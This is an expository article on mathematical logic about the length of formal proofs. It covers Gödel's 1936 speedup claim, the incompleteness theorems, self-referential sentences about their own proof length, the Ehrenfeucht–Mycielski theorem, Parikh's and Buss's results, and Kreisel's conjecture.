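# Gödel's speedup theorem, incompleteness and true statements without short proofs

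## Proofs, their length and the strength of axioms

The study of proof length, a branch of mathematical logic, concerns how long the shortest proof of a statement must be when every step is written out from a fixed set of axioms, and how much shorter that proof becomes with stronger axioms. The subject grew out of the incompleteness theorems. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* that any workable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In 1936 he claimed that stronger axioms also shorten the proofs of some statements that weaker axioms can already prove, by more than any computable factor. Buss (1994) gave the first publicly known proof of this claim in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*.

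### Formal proofs and how to measure them

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms with fixed rules of inference, such that a computer can tell whether a given formula is an axiom and whether a given step obeys a rule. There may be infinitely many axioms, as long as a program can recognise them. A formal proof is a finite list of formulas, ending with the theorem, in which each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A checker is a program that reads a list of formulas and accepts it if it is a proof and rejects it otherwise. The definition in Pudlák's *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998) also requires that checking take polynomial time, meaning that the running time stays below some fixed power of the length of the input.

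Here is a complete formal proof that 1 + 1 = 2. The symbol S means "the next number after", so 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. The symbol ∀ means "for every".

| Line | Formula | Reason | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀x∀y(x+Sy=S(x+y)) | axiom | 17 |
| 2 | ∀y(S0+Sy=S(S0+y)) | line 1, with S0 for x | 17 |
| 3 | S0+S0=S(S0+0) | line 2, with 0 for y | 13 |
| 4 | ∀x(x+0=x) | axiom | 9 |
| 5 | S0+0=S0 | line 4, with S0 for x | 7 |
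| 6 | S0+S0=SS0 | lines 3 and 5, equals for equals | 9 |

Its length in lines is 6 and its length in symbols is 72. Both numbers depend on the details of the logic. A proof of 2 + 2 = 4 in the same style takes 8 lines, but Trinity College Dublin's *Formal proofs* takes 23, because its rules do not assume that a numeral names anything, and the first nine lines prove that 0, 1 and 2 exist.

The choice of theory affects proof length far more. In Metamath, a public library of computer-checked proofs, the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 from the axioms of set theory takes 26,323 steps spread over 2,913 smaller theorems. Much of that length comes from treating 2 and 4 as complex numbers, which have to be constructed from sets. The count also assumes that a general lemma can be proved once and then reused. Without such reuse, the proof would take about 7.4 × 10²⁸ steps by Metamath's calculation.

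A proof has at least as many symbols as lines, but it can have far more, because a single line may hold a very long formula. A theorem about one measure therefore need not hold for the other. Formal length is counted with all abbreviations written out in full. Gödel already counted formulas this way, calling definitions "in principle superfluous", but removing them can make formulas enormous. The logician Robert Solovay (1998) calculated that the number 1, as the French collective Bourbaki defined it in its treatise on the foundations of mathematics, expands to about 4.524 × 10¹² symbols, or about 2.41 × 10⁵⁴ if Bourbaki's primitive ordered pair is replaced by the usual set-theoretic one. *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs in First Order Logic*, by Krajíček and Pudlák, gives a reasonable bound on the number of symbols in terms of the number of lines when the language has no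 function symbols. When the language has function symbols, such as +, formulas can contain very large terms and bounds are hard to find.

### A ladder of theories

The strength of axioms is easiest to see by moving from weaker systems to stronger ones. This comparison uses the notion of a computable function, which is a function from numbers to numbers for which some program, given any input, eventually stops with the right output. Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact definition in the 1930s, and the definitions turned out to be equivalent. A computable function is primitive recursive if a program can calculate it using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before each loop starts. Addition, multiplication and powers are all primitive recursive.

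The descriptions of the theories below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* and, for the stronger theories, its *Independence and Large Cardinals*.

| Theory | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Robinson arithmetic (Q) | Seven axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication |
| Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) | Equations defining every primitive recursive function, and induction for formulas without "for all" or "there is" |
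| Peano arithmetic (PA) | Induction for every formula about numbers |
| Arithmetic of order 2 | Sets of numbers, one for each property the language can express |
| Arithmetic of order 3, 4, … | Sets of those sets, and so on, one level at a time |
| Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with choice (ZFC) | All those levels at once, and infinitely many levels beyond them |
| ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal | An infinite size so large that the sets below it already satisfy all the axioms of ZFC |

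Q is too weak to prove that addition is associative (Cheng 2020, *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*), but it can still prove the correct sum of any two given numbers.

From PA upwards, each theory proves that the ones before it are free of contradiction. It can do so because sets can be built in levels, starting with the empty set and repeatedly forming the set of all subsets of the level before. The first infinite level provides a structure in which the axioms of PA are true, the next does the same for arithmetic of order 2, and the next for order 3. A theory that proves such a structure exists also proves that the axioms true in it are consistent, because no structure makes a contradiction true. ZFC proves that the levels for every finite order exist. It cannot prove that a level satisfying ZFC itself exists, but an inaccessible cardinal supplies one. According to the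 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first three infinite levels already cover most of standard mathematics, but inaccessible cardinals, at the top of the table, turn up in the logic of Lean, a program in which mathematicians write and check formal proofs.

### Which truths a theory can reach

This subject mostly concerns two kinds of sentence. A universal sentence states that every number passes some mechanical test, meaning a test that a program finishes on every input. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. An existential sentence states that some number passes a mechanical test, for instance that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes.

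True existential sentences are always provable, even in Q. If some number passes the test, checking 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually reach it. Verifying that it passes is a finite calculation, and Q can reproduce every step in the manner of the six-line proof above. One last line concludes that such a number exists. The proof may be very long, since its length grows with the calculation and the first number that passes may be enormous.

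This method does not work for universal sentences, because checking cases one by one never ends and a proof must. Proving a universal sentence takes a general argument, which the axioms may not supply. Every false universal sentence does have a refutation in Q, namely the calculation for a counterexample. A demonstration that PA can neither prove nor refute Goldbach's conjecture would therefore show that the conjecture is true.

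A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is arithmetically sound if every arithmetical sentence it proves is true of the natural numbers. Soundness is the stronger property, but if a consistent theory containing Q proves a universal sentence, that sentence must be true. Otherwise the theory would also prove a counterexample and contradict itself. A consistent theory can, however, prove a false existential sentence.

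### The incompleteness theorems

By the first incompleteness theorem, every consistent theory T containing Q has a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes. By the second, a consistent theory T with slightly more arithmetic than Q (PRA is enough) does not prove Con(T), the arithmetical sentence expressing that T is consistent. Gödel worked with a version of the system of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and needed an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency for the first theorem. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough. According to Zach's *Kurt Gödel, 'Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme I'*, David Hilbert had assumed that arithmetic was complete and had hoped for a consistency proof by elementary means. Gödel only sketched a proof of the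 second theorem and promised a sequel that never appeared. Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof in 1939.

Gödel's proof assigns a number to every formula and every list of formulas, so that "p codes a proof in T of the formula with code q" becomes a mechanical test on two numbers, one that T can express. Gödel constructed a sentence G such that T proves that G is equivalent to "no number codes a proof of G". If T proved G, some number would code that proof, T could prove this by calculation, and T would then prove the negation of G as well. So a consistent T does not prove G, and since G is equivalent to the statement that T does not prove it, G is true. If T proves no false existential sentences, it does not refute G either, because the negation of G amounts to the false existential sentence that a proof of G exists. The second theorem follows from carrying out the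 first half of this reasoning inside T, which gives a proof in T of "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, so a consistent T does not prove its own consistency.

The second theorem also shows that a consistent theory can be unsound. Suppose PA is consistent, and let T be PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. Then T is also consistent, because a contradiction in T would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which the theorem rules out. But T proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA, which is false.

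A sentence is unprovable only relative to a theory. People often take the first theorem to mean that some truths cannot be proved at all, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly calls a misunderstanding. Adding G to T as an axiom gives a one-line proof of G. A less trivial remedy is to move to higher-order arithmetic. Arithmetic of order 2 proves Con(PA) but not its own consistency, which arithmetic of order 3 proves. Gödel remarked in a footnote that moving to suitable higher types (sets, sets of sets and so on) always decides the sentences his method produces.

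### No proof, only long proofs, or a proof nobody has found

A true sentence can be hard or impossible to prove in a theory T for different reasons. It may have no proof in T at all, as with Con(T) when T is consistent. Proving it then requires a new axiom, however much cleverness or computing power is available.

A sentence may instead have proofs in T that are all too long for anyone to write down. It is still a theorem, and a program that lists every proof in T would eventually reach it. Such sentences must exist. Cheng gives the standard result that for a consistent theory containing Q, no program can correctly decide which sentences are provable. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A program could then decide whether any sentence was provable by computing f(n) and checking every string of symbols up to that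 length. Since no program can do this, for any computable bound, some theorem of T has no proof within it. Gödel's speedup claim concerns the possibility that a stronger theory proves the same theorem in a page.

Finally, T may have a short proof that nobody has found. A short proof can be checked quickly, but searching for one can take a long time. The six-line proof above uses nine different symbols, and there are about 5 × 10⁶⁸ strings of 72 symbols over that alphabet, even ignoring line breaks. In this case, a good idea or a better search program would be enough to find the proof, without changing the axioms.

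The fact that a problem is open does not show why it is hard. Pudlák described the ideal result as showing that a particular theorem whose known proofs are all long, such as the four colour theorem on colouring maps, has no short proof in a standard theory like set theory. In 1998 he judged this "a very distant goal". At the time, logicians could establish such lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural statements in very weak systems. Failure to find a short proof is only weak evidence that none exists, because people can search so few of the possible proofs.

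### How fast lengths can grow

Even an exponential function such as 2ⁿ exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰, once n reaches 266. *The Busy Beaver That Ate the Tree* uses this number for comparison, and proof lengths are regularly much larger.

Each faster function comes from repeating the one before it. If we start from 1 each time, doubling n times gives 2ⁿ, and applying "2 to the power of" n times gives the tower function, a stack of n twos. Applying the tower function n times gives an even faster function, and the list continues without end. The Ackermann function, in one common version, takes an input n and evaluates the nth function on this list at n, with doubling as the first.

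| n | Exponential | Tower | Ackermann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |
| 5 | 32 | a number with 19,729 digits | far beyond any tower one could write out |

Every function on the list is primitive recursive, and the Ackermann function eventually outgrows them all. PA is strong enough to prove that the Ackermann function has a value for every input, but PRA is not. A program of a few lines can compute the function, so by the argument about bounds above, some theorem of PA with n symbols has no proof in PA shorter than the function's value at n. The same holds for any faster computable function.

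## Gödel's 1936 claim that higher-order systems shorten proofs

Gödel's note "Über die Länge von Beweisen" ("On the length of proofs") fills two pages in the proceedings of a Viennese mathematical colloquium. It compares arithmetic of order i with arithmetic of order i + 1, where order 1 is PA. The higher theory keeps every axiom and rule of the lower one, so no theorem's shortest proof gets longer. Gödel claimed that for any computable function φ, some theorem of order i has a proof of length l in order i + 1, but no proof of length φ(l) or less in order i. If φ is the Ackermann function, for example, a theorem with a 100-line proof in order i + 1 may need more than φ(100) lines in order i.

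Gödel measured the length of a proof in lines, and he never gave a proof of his claim, as Buss points out in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (2021). The corresponding claim for length measured in symbols is much easier to prove.

### Why some theorems have only long proofs

The undecidability of theoremhood already implies that no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. In *Long and short proofs*, Calude and Staiger (2022) show that, for any computable bound, no program can recognise the theorems that have no proof within it. A program can recognise the theorems that do have a proof within the bound, so a second program that recognised the remaining theorems would make theoremhood decidable. Taking n² as the bound, where n is the theorem's length, they also show that the shortest proof can exceed any fixed multiple of n, answering a question that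 F. H. Norwood had called open in 1982.

The argument works only for undecidable theories. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is decidable, so it has a computable bound on the length of shortest proofs. A program can determine which of the finitely many sentences of n symbols are theorems, search for the shortest proof of each, and output the length of the longest of these proofs.

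However, undecidability alone does not prove Gödel's claim. It does not identify any particular theorem with a long proof, and it concerns only one theory at a time. Second-order arithmetic is also undecidable, so like PA it has theorems with only long proofs, and undecidability does not rule out that the same theorems need long proofs in both.

### A sentence about its own proofs

A variant of the sentence G from Gödel's incompleteness proof fills both gaps. For each number N, let G(N) be the sentence "this sentence has no proof in PA of fewer than N symbols". More exactly, PA proves that G(N) is equivalent to "no string of fewer than N symbols is a proof of G(N) in PA". In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) used a computer to check the technique that produced G. The same technique also produces a single formula G(x) that gives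 G(N) when N replaces x.

If PA is consistent, G(N) is true. Suppose PA had a proof of G(N) with fewer than N symbols. Checking that proof and counting its symbols is a finite calculation, which PA can reproduce. PA would therefore prove that such a proof exists, which is the negation of G(N). But PA would also prove G(N), so it would be inconsistent.

PA also proves G(N), by exhaustive search. Only finitely many strings have fewer than N symbols. For each one, PA can show by calculation that it is not a proof of G(N), and a last step combines these results into G(N). Even with an alphabet of nine symbols, this proof has to deal with more than 9ᴺ⁻¹ strings. There may be shorter proofs, but none has fewer than N symbols, because G(N) states this and is true. The original G rules out proofs of every length, so no finite search can establish it.

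Every proof of G(N) in PA is long, but the argument for its truth took one short paragraph. That argument assumed the consistency of PA, which is not provable in PA. The rest of the reasoning can be formalized in PA for all numbers at once, which gives a proof in PA of "if PA is consistent, then G(x) holds for every x". Adding Con(PA) as an axiom gives "G(x) holds for every x", and substituting N for x gives G(N).

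The proof of the general statement has the same length whatever N is. Only the substitution depends on N, and it adds a fixed number of copies of the numeral for N. If that numeral were 0 with N copies of S in front, it would have more than N symbols, and the new axiom would not shorten the proof. A numeral based on binary digits is far shorter. If t is a term for some number, (SS0×t) is a term for twice that number, and an S in front adds one. Each binary digit after the first therefore adds at most seven symbols, so apart from the fixed part, the proof of G(N) from Con(PA) is roughly log N symbols long.

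Let N be 10¹⁰⁰. It has 333 binary digits, so its numeral takes fewer than 2,400 symbols, but every proof of G(N) in PA has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. Calude and Staiger discuss the same kind of sentence for any N above 10⁸⁰, and note that nobody could write the proof down even with one symbol on each particle of ordinary matter in the universe. With Con(PA) as an axiom, a proof of G(N) could be stored on a phone even if the part that doesn't depend on N took a billion symbols.

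The lower bound on proofs in PA depends on PA being consistent. If PA had an m-symbol proof of a contradiction, it could derive G(N) from that contradiction in a few more steps. For N much larger than m, G(N) would then have a short proof and be false.

G(N) is not a difficult theorem in any ordinary sense. A program can easily recognise the sentences G(N), and one argument establishes them all. According to Calude and Staiger, Juris Hartmanis found in 1976 that theories such as PA and ZFC have infinite sets of "trivially true" theorems, which a program can recognise within a computable limit on memory, but whose proofs are as long as those of the hardest theorems. Hartmanis measured a proof by the memory a machine uses to accept the theorem, but the sentences G(N) behave the same way when length is counted in symbols. The length of a theorem's shortest proof is therefore a poor guide to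 how deep the theorem is.

### Defining truth one order up

The higher theory in Gödel's claim proves Con(PA), or the corresponding statement for order i, instead of assuming it as an extra axiom. It does so by defining truth for the sentences of the theory below.

PA cannot define truth for its own sentences, a result known as Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth. If a formula of PA held of exactly the codes of true sentences, the self-reference technique would produce a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it were not true.

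Arithmetic of order 2 can define truth for PA because a set of numbers can serve as a list of true sentences. Call a set X of codes a truth list of depth n if it covers the sentences of PA with at most n logical symbols and obeys the following rules:

- an equation is in X exactly when its two sides have the same value;
- "not A" is in X exactly when A is not;
- "A and B" is in X exactly when A and B both are;
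- "for every x, A(x)" is in X exactly when A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on all are.

The remaining logical symbols can be defined from these. For each depth, the rules determine exactly what X contains. Arithmetic of order 2 can prove by induction that exactly one truth list exists for each n, since the true equations form the first list and each list defines the next. A sentence is then true if it is on the list for its depth.

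The consistency proof shows that every line of a proof in PA is true. The axioms for addition and multiplication are true by calculation. The induction axiom for a formula A is true because the numbers satisfying A form a set, and arithmetic of order 2 has induction for sets. The rules of inference preserve truth. By induction on the number of lines, every theorem of PA is therefore true, and since 0 = 1 is not true, PA does not prove it. PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed depth, but no single formula of PA defines it for all depths, so PA cannot carry out the induction on lines for all its proofs at once.

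Arithmetic of order 2 also has variables for sets of numbers, and most of these sets have no name in the language. A truth list therefore has to record which formulas hold of which sets. A single set of numbers can encode a formula together with values for all its variables, so the truth list becomes a set of sets of numbers, which is an object of order 3 arithmetic. The same construction works at every higher order.

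### The speedup in symbols

G(N) can also be defined for proofs in arithmetic of order i instead of PA. Arithmetic of order i + 1 has a proof of fixed length that order i is consistent, and from there it proves G(N) in roughly log N more symbols, while any proof in order i needs at least N. G(N) is a universal sentence about numbers that doesn't mention sets, but its short proof uses the sets of the higher order.

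This speedup is only exponential, because the numeral for N takes up about log N symbols. To get a larger one, the sentence can describe N by a program. Let f be any computable function, and let H(n) be the sentence "this sentence has no proof in order i of fewer than f(n) symbols". In full, H(n) is equivalent to the statement that if the program for f outputs y on input n, then no string of fewer than y symbols is a proof of H(n) in order i. The earlier arguments carry over:

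- Order i proves H(n) by running the program and then checking every string of fewer than f(n) symbols.
- Every proof of H(n) in order i has at least f(n) symbols.
- Order i + 1 proves H(n) in roughly log n symbols plus a constant, which depends on f but not on n.

If f(n) is 10 to the power 10ⁿ, for instance, the shortest proof of H(100) in order i has at least a googolplex of symbols, although 100 has only seven binary digits.

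Gödel's claim, with symbols in place of lines, now follows. Let φ be any computable function. We may assume that φ never decreases, since otherwise we can replace φ(n) with the largest of φ(0), φ(1), …, φ(n). Let f(n) = φ(n) + 1, and let l be the length of the short proof of H(n) in order i + 1. Because log n grows much more slowly than n, l is smaller than n for every large enough n. For these n, any proof of H(n) in order i has at least φ(n) + 1 symbols, which is more than φ(l). There are therefore infinitely many such theorems.

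The argument covers every computable function, even one that order i + 1 cannot prove to have a value for every input, because H(n) concerns only outputs that the program produces. Pudlák gives a version based on finite consistency statements, which state that a theory has no proof of a contradiction up to a certain length. His sentences also state that f(n) exists, and his theorem covers only functions that the weaker theory proves to have a value for every input.

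A bound on the speedup in symbols exists, but no program can compute it. Order i + 1 has only finitely many proofs of at most l symbols. Each theorem they prove that is also a theorem of order i has a shortest proof in order i, and the length of the longest of these shortest proofs is the bound for l.

Buss credits Andrzej Mostowski's 1952 book *Sentences Undecidable in Formalized Arithmetic* and a two-page 1971 paper by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski with proving the claim when proof length is measured in symbols.

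### Why lines need a different argument

The speedup in symbols does not imply a speedup in lines, and rewriting the sentence to count lines does not produce one. The sentence "this sentence has no proof in order i of fewer than N lines" is true by the same reasoning as before, and order i + 1 has a short proof of it. But order i can no longer prove it by exhaustive search because, as Buss notes in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, infinitely many proofs have at most a given number of lines, since their formulas can be arbitrarily complex. Order i may therefore not prove the sentence at all, and Gödel's claim concerns only theorems that both theories prove.

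The claim about lines can be false if the axioms have a peculiar form. Using a method of the logician William Craig, Buss describes a set of axioms that has the same theorems as PA, but with a proof of each theorem in a constant number of lines. For every theorem A and every ordinary proof of A, with code k, the sentence "A and k = k" is an axiom. A program can recognise these axioms by decoding k and checking the proof, and A follows from its axiom almost immediately. With PA in this form, moving to order 2 can save at most a constant number of lines. The method does not help if we count symbols, because the numeral for k encodes the whole ordinary proof.

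Any proof of Gödel's original claim therefore has to restrict the form of the axioms. In 1973 Rohit Parikh considered theories whose axioms and rules come from a finite number of templates, such as "if P, then if Q, then P", where any formulas can replace P and Q. In 1994 Buss proved the claim for proof length measured in lines, using a looser version of this condition that also allows every tautology as an axiom.

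## How any new axiom shortens some proofs, 1956 to 1994

Gödel's 1936 note compared the lengths of the shortest proofs in different theories. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, he asked how much work it takes to find out whether a proof of a given length exists.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

A machine can decide whether a formula F of first-order logic, the logic behind PA and ZFC, has a proof of n symbols by trying every string of that length, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n. Gödel defined φ(n) as the number of steps that the best machine needs for the hardest formula F, and asked how fast φ(n) grows. He wrote, in the translation that Buss reproduces, that φ(n) is at least k·n for some constant k, and that it was "completely within the realm of possibility" that φ(n) grows no faster than k·n or k·n². No better lower bound seemed within reach,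 and mathematicians had already found savings of this size over trial and error in other finite problems.

Gödel wrote that such a machine could replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, except for the choice of axioms. The mathematician would pick n so large that if the machine found no answer, further thought would be pointless.

Gödel's question is a form of what is now called the P versus NP problem. P consists of the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP consists of those for which a program can check a proposed justification of "yes" in polynomial time, as it can check a proof. Gödel's problem is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. So φ(n) stays below some fixed power of n if and only if P = NP, and growth as slow as k·n² would be a stronger result than P = NP. A machine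 of this kind could also write out the proof one symbol at a time, by testing at each step which symbol can be continued to a complete proof of n symbols.

Buss proved Gödel's lower bound in 1995. Suppose a machine M is claimed to decide within δn steps, for a small constant δ, whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols. Buss constructs a formula F that amounts to "M does not accept this formula within δn steps". If M accepts F in that time, F is false and has no proof, so M is wrong. If M does not, F is true, and Buss shows that it then has a proof of at most n symbols, so M is wrong in this case too. Most of the work is in describing M's run compactly enough to keep the proof that short.

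Buss also argues against Gödel's optimism. He reasons that mathematics is hard for people and machines even when they work together, and that part of the difficulty lies in questions about proofs of moderate length, so no feasible method answers all such questions. But the premise that mathematics is hard rests on experience, and a good enough machine would refute it.

A fast machine would not make any proof shorter. The sentence G(N), built by Gödel's method, states that it has no proof in PA of fewer than N symbols, and a machine would still need at least N steps to write out its proof in PA. A new axiom can shorten some proofs, and Gödel left the choice of axioms to people.

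In 1971 Parikh found theorems of PA for which PA can prove that a proof exists much faster than it can prove the theorem itself. Buss reports that the gap can exceed any primitive recursive function. This can happen with G(N). Either some string of fewer than N symbols is a proof of G(N), or none is, in which case checking every such string amounts to a proof of G(N). PA can carry out this reasoning in roughly log N symbols without deciding which case holds.

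### The Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem

Gödel's claim is about theories one order apart. In 1971 Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski showed that adding a single new axiom is enough to shorten some proofs, and that almost any new axiom works.

T + A is the theory T with the sentence A added as an axiom. A theory is undecidable if no program can tell which sentences the theory proves. If T + not-A is undecidable, then for every computable function f, some theorem of T has a proof of l symbols in T + A but no proof of f(l) symbols or fewer in T.

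To prove this, suppose that some f were an exception. Every theorem of T with a proof of l symbols in T + A would then have a proof of at most f(l) symbols in T. As before, we may assume that f never decreases. A program could now decide whether T + not-A proves a given sentence B:

1. It forms the sentence "A or B". T proves this sentence exactly when T + not-A proves B, because "A or B" means the same as "if not A, then B".
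2. It writes down a proof of "A or B" in T + A. This takes three lines, whatever B is: the axiom A, the logical axiom "if A, then A or B", and the conclusion. Let m be the number of symbols in these lines.
3. It computes f(m) and checks every string of at most f(m) symbols. If T proves "A or B" at all, one of these strings is a proof of it in T.

The program would make T + not-A decidable, contrary to the assumption. So no such f exists.

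For arithmetic the condition is easy to meet. If T contains Q and does not prove A, then T + not-A is consistent, and therefore undecidable, because no consistent theory containing Q is decidable. If T does prove A, the new axiom shortens proofs by at most a fixed number of symbols, since one can put the proof of A in front of any proof that uses it. A new axiom for arithmetic therefore either shortens proofs by a bounded amount or shortens some of them by more than any computable function.

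A doesn't have to be true to shorten proofs, so the fact that an axiom shortens proofs is no evidence that it is true. If PA is arithmetically sound, it proves neither Con(PA) nor the negation of Con(PA), so adding either one shortens some of its proofs enormously. Even adding the axiom 0 = 1 shortens proofs, because every statement follows from it in a few lines.

### How artificial is the speedup?

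The shortened theorems have the form "A or B". The short proof assumes A and doesn't depend on B, while a proof in T must derive B from the negation of A. If A is Con(PA), then B is some consequence of the assumption that PA is inconsistent. Someone who accepts Con(PA) has little reason to care about "PA is consistent or B". The proof by contradiction also doesn't identify a particular B.

However, any large speedup produces theorems of the form "A or B", so the form itself is not the problem. Suppose C is a theorem of T with a short proof in T + A but only very long proofs in T. Then T has a proof of "if A, then C" that is not much longer than the short proof of C in T + A. If T also had a short proof of "A or C", the two would combine into a short proof of C in T. So "A or C" has only long proofs in T. For instance, every proof in PA of "PA is consistent or G(N)" has almost N symbols when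 N is large.

The same combination shows that the undecidability condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If T + not-A is decidable, a program can list the sentences C of at most l symbols that T + not-A proves, and find a proof in T of "A or C" for each. This gives a computable bound on the speedup.

The choice of B remains artificial. The theorem shows that hard cases exist for every unprovable A, but it gives no reason to expect one among the statements that mathematicians try to prove.

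Saitou and Noguchi checked the theorem in Lean. Their version for arithmetic assumes that T does not prove A and that T has induction at least for formulas of the form "some number passes a mechanical test". For other theories, they assume directly that T + not-A is undecidable. To derive the arithmetic version from this one, they also checked that every consistent theory with that much induction is undecidable.

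They measure a proof by the number that encodes it, which is roughly 2ⁿ for a proof of n characters. This makes no essential difference, because a program can convert a bound on one measure into a bound on the other, and the theorem covers every computable function. They also checked a version of the bounded self-referential sentences, and describe the work as a first step towards formalizing the study of feasible proofs. The 1971 argument is short and was hardly in doubt, so the main gain is an exact statement of its assumptions that other computer-checked proofs can use.

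### What a single line can hide

If we count lines instead of symbols, step 3 of the argument fails, because a line can hold a formula of any size and the program would have infinitely many proofs to check.

A proof can contain a very large formula that does not appear in the theorem. For example, a proof that some number has a property can include a line stating that a particular number has it, written as a numeral with 10¹⁰⁰ copies of the successor symbol S. The next line can then state only that such a number exists.

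In 1973 Parikh got around this for a version of PA in which S is the only function symbol. Addition and multiplication appear as relations, so the formula for "x + y = z" has no term for the sum. Parikh used the skeleton of a proof, which lists the rule or template behind each line and the earlier lines it uses, but leaves out the formulas. Only finitely many skeletons have k lines, so a program can go through them one at a time and check whether any formulas turn the skeleton into a proof of the given theorem.

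That question amounts to solving a system of equations between unknown formulas. A standard algorithm finds the simplest logical structure that solves it, leaving only the terms unknown. In Parikh's language every term is a row of S's followed by 0 or a variable, so substituting one term into another adds their numbers of S's. The remaining conditions are equations such as a + b = c, which belong to Presburger arithmetic, the decidable arithmetic of addition. So a program can decide whether a sentence has a proof of k lines in this version of PA.

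This repairs Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's argument. Let T be Parikh's version of PA, and let A be any sentence that T does not prove. With A as an axiom, every sentence "A or B" has a three-line proof. Without A, no fixed number k of lines is enough to prove all theorems of this form. If it were, checking for a k-line proof of "A or B" would decide whether T + not-A proves B, but T + not-A is undecidable. Any new axiom therefore shortens the proofs of infinitely many theorems to three lines, with no bound on the number of lines saved.

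The method fails when + is a function symbol, because terms then branch and a term's length no longer determines it. Warren Goldfarb proved in 1981 that the general problem of solving such equations for unknown terms is undecidable. In 1991 Buss proved that, for one formulation of first-order logic, no program can decide whether a statement has a proof of k lines.

### Kreisel's conjecture

Parikh's method also shows that if, for some fixed k, his version of PA proves each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on in at most k lines, then it proves "A(x) for every x".

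The condition that A(n) has a k-line proof can be written as a formula of Presburger arithmetic about n. That formula is true for every n, and Presburger arithmetic proves all its true sentences, so PA proves that every A(n) has a k-line proof. The formulas in these proofs need only bounded depth, and PA can define truth for formulas up to any fixed depth. PA therefore proves that A(n) is true for every n.

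Gödel's claim for orders 1 and 2 follows in Parikh's language. Arithmetic of order 2 proves that PA has no contradiction of any length, and each statement "PA has no contradiction of length n or less" then follows in a fixed number of further lines. If PA also proved all these statements in a fixed number of lines, it would prove the general statement, which is its own consistency.

The logician Georg Kreisel conjectured that the same step from cases to a general law works for PA in its usual language, with + and × as function symbols. The idea is that a proof of k lines cannot use every S in a very long numeral. Pudlák makes this precise for theories with finitely many axioms, in a sketch of a result that Miyatake first proved in 1980. Pudlák fixes a skeleton and treats the numeral n in A(n) as unknown. The most general solution either determines the whole numeral, which is possible only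 below some bound, or determines its first few S's and leaves the rest as a variable. Above the bound only the second case is possible, so the proof also works for every larger number. A(n) can be proved separately for each of the finitely many numbers below the bound.

In full PA, which has infinitely many induction axioms, the conditions on terms no longer form equations of this kind. Matthias Baaz proposed a programme for proving the conjecture anyway, but by 1998 it had succeeded only for a theory with restricted induction, in 1993 work by Baaz and Pudlák.

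The conjecture depends on how one writes the axioms. Suppose we add every true sum and product of two numerals to PA as an axiom. PA already proves all of these, so its theorems stay the same. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, completing work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, showed that any mechanical test on numbers can be expressed by a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the number passes. One such test is whether n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Verifying a solution takes the same number of sums and products for every n, and each is now a single axiom, so one limit on the number of lines holds for the proofs of all the cases. But the statement that every n passes is equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA does not prove. In 2007 Pavel Hrubeš published further counterexamples in *Theories very close to PA where Kreisel's conjecture is false*.

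Cavagnetto's *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture* describes the conjecture for PA with its usual axioms as an open problem, and Buss still treated it as unsettled in July 2021.

### Buss's proof of Gödel's claim

Buss proved a speedup theorem in 1994 without relying on the conjecture. For each i, he found infinitely many theorems of order-i arithmetic that can each be proved in at most k lines in order-(i + 1) arithmetic, for one fixed k, although no fixed number of lines is enough to prove all of them in order-i arithmetic. Parikh and Jan Krajíček had obtained such results only for languages without + and × as function symbols.

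This is stronger than what Gödel claimed. If k lines are enough in the higher order but no fixed number of lines is enough in the lower order, then no function, computable or not, bounds the speedup. When length is measured in symbols, there is always a function that bounds it.

As when proof length is counted in symbols, arithmetic of order i + 1 proves a general law and gets each case from it by substitution, which takes one line however long the numeral is. Arithmetic of order i proves every case but not the law, and its proofs need more lines as the numerals grow.

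Buss remarks that consistency statements do not seem to give a proof here, so he uses sentences about the number of lines in their own proofs. Let L(N) be "this sentence has no proof in order i of fewer than N lines". By the same reasoning as for G(N), order i cannot prove L(N) in fewer than N lines, and order i + 1 proves "L(x) for every x".

It remains to show that order i proves L(N), which cannot be done by exhaustive search. One way uses a bound on formula depth that Pudlák attributes to Parikh, William Farmer and Krajíček. Any sentence with a proof of N lines has an N-line proof whose formulas have depth at most proportional to N plus the length of the sentence. Order i can define truth up to that depth and prove that such proofs have true conclusions. So if L(N) had a proof of fewer than N lines, L(N) would be true, and there would be no such proof. This argument proves L(N) in order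 i, but each larger N needs a truth definition that covers deeper formulas. The depth bound can also fail unless the axioms come from finitely many templates.

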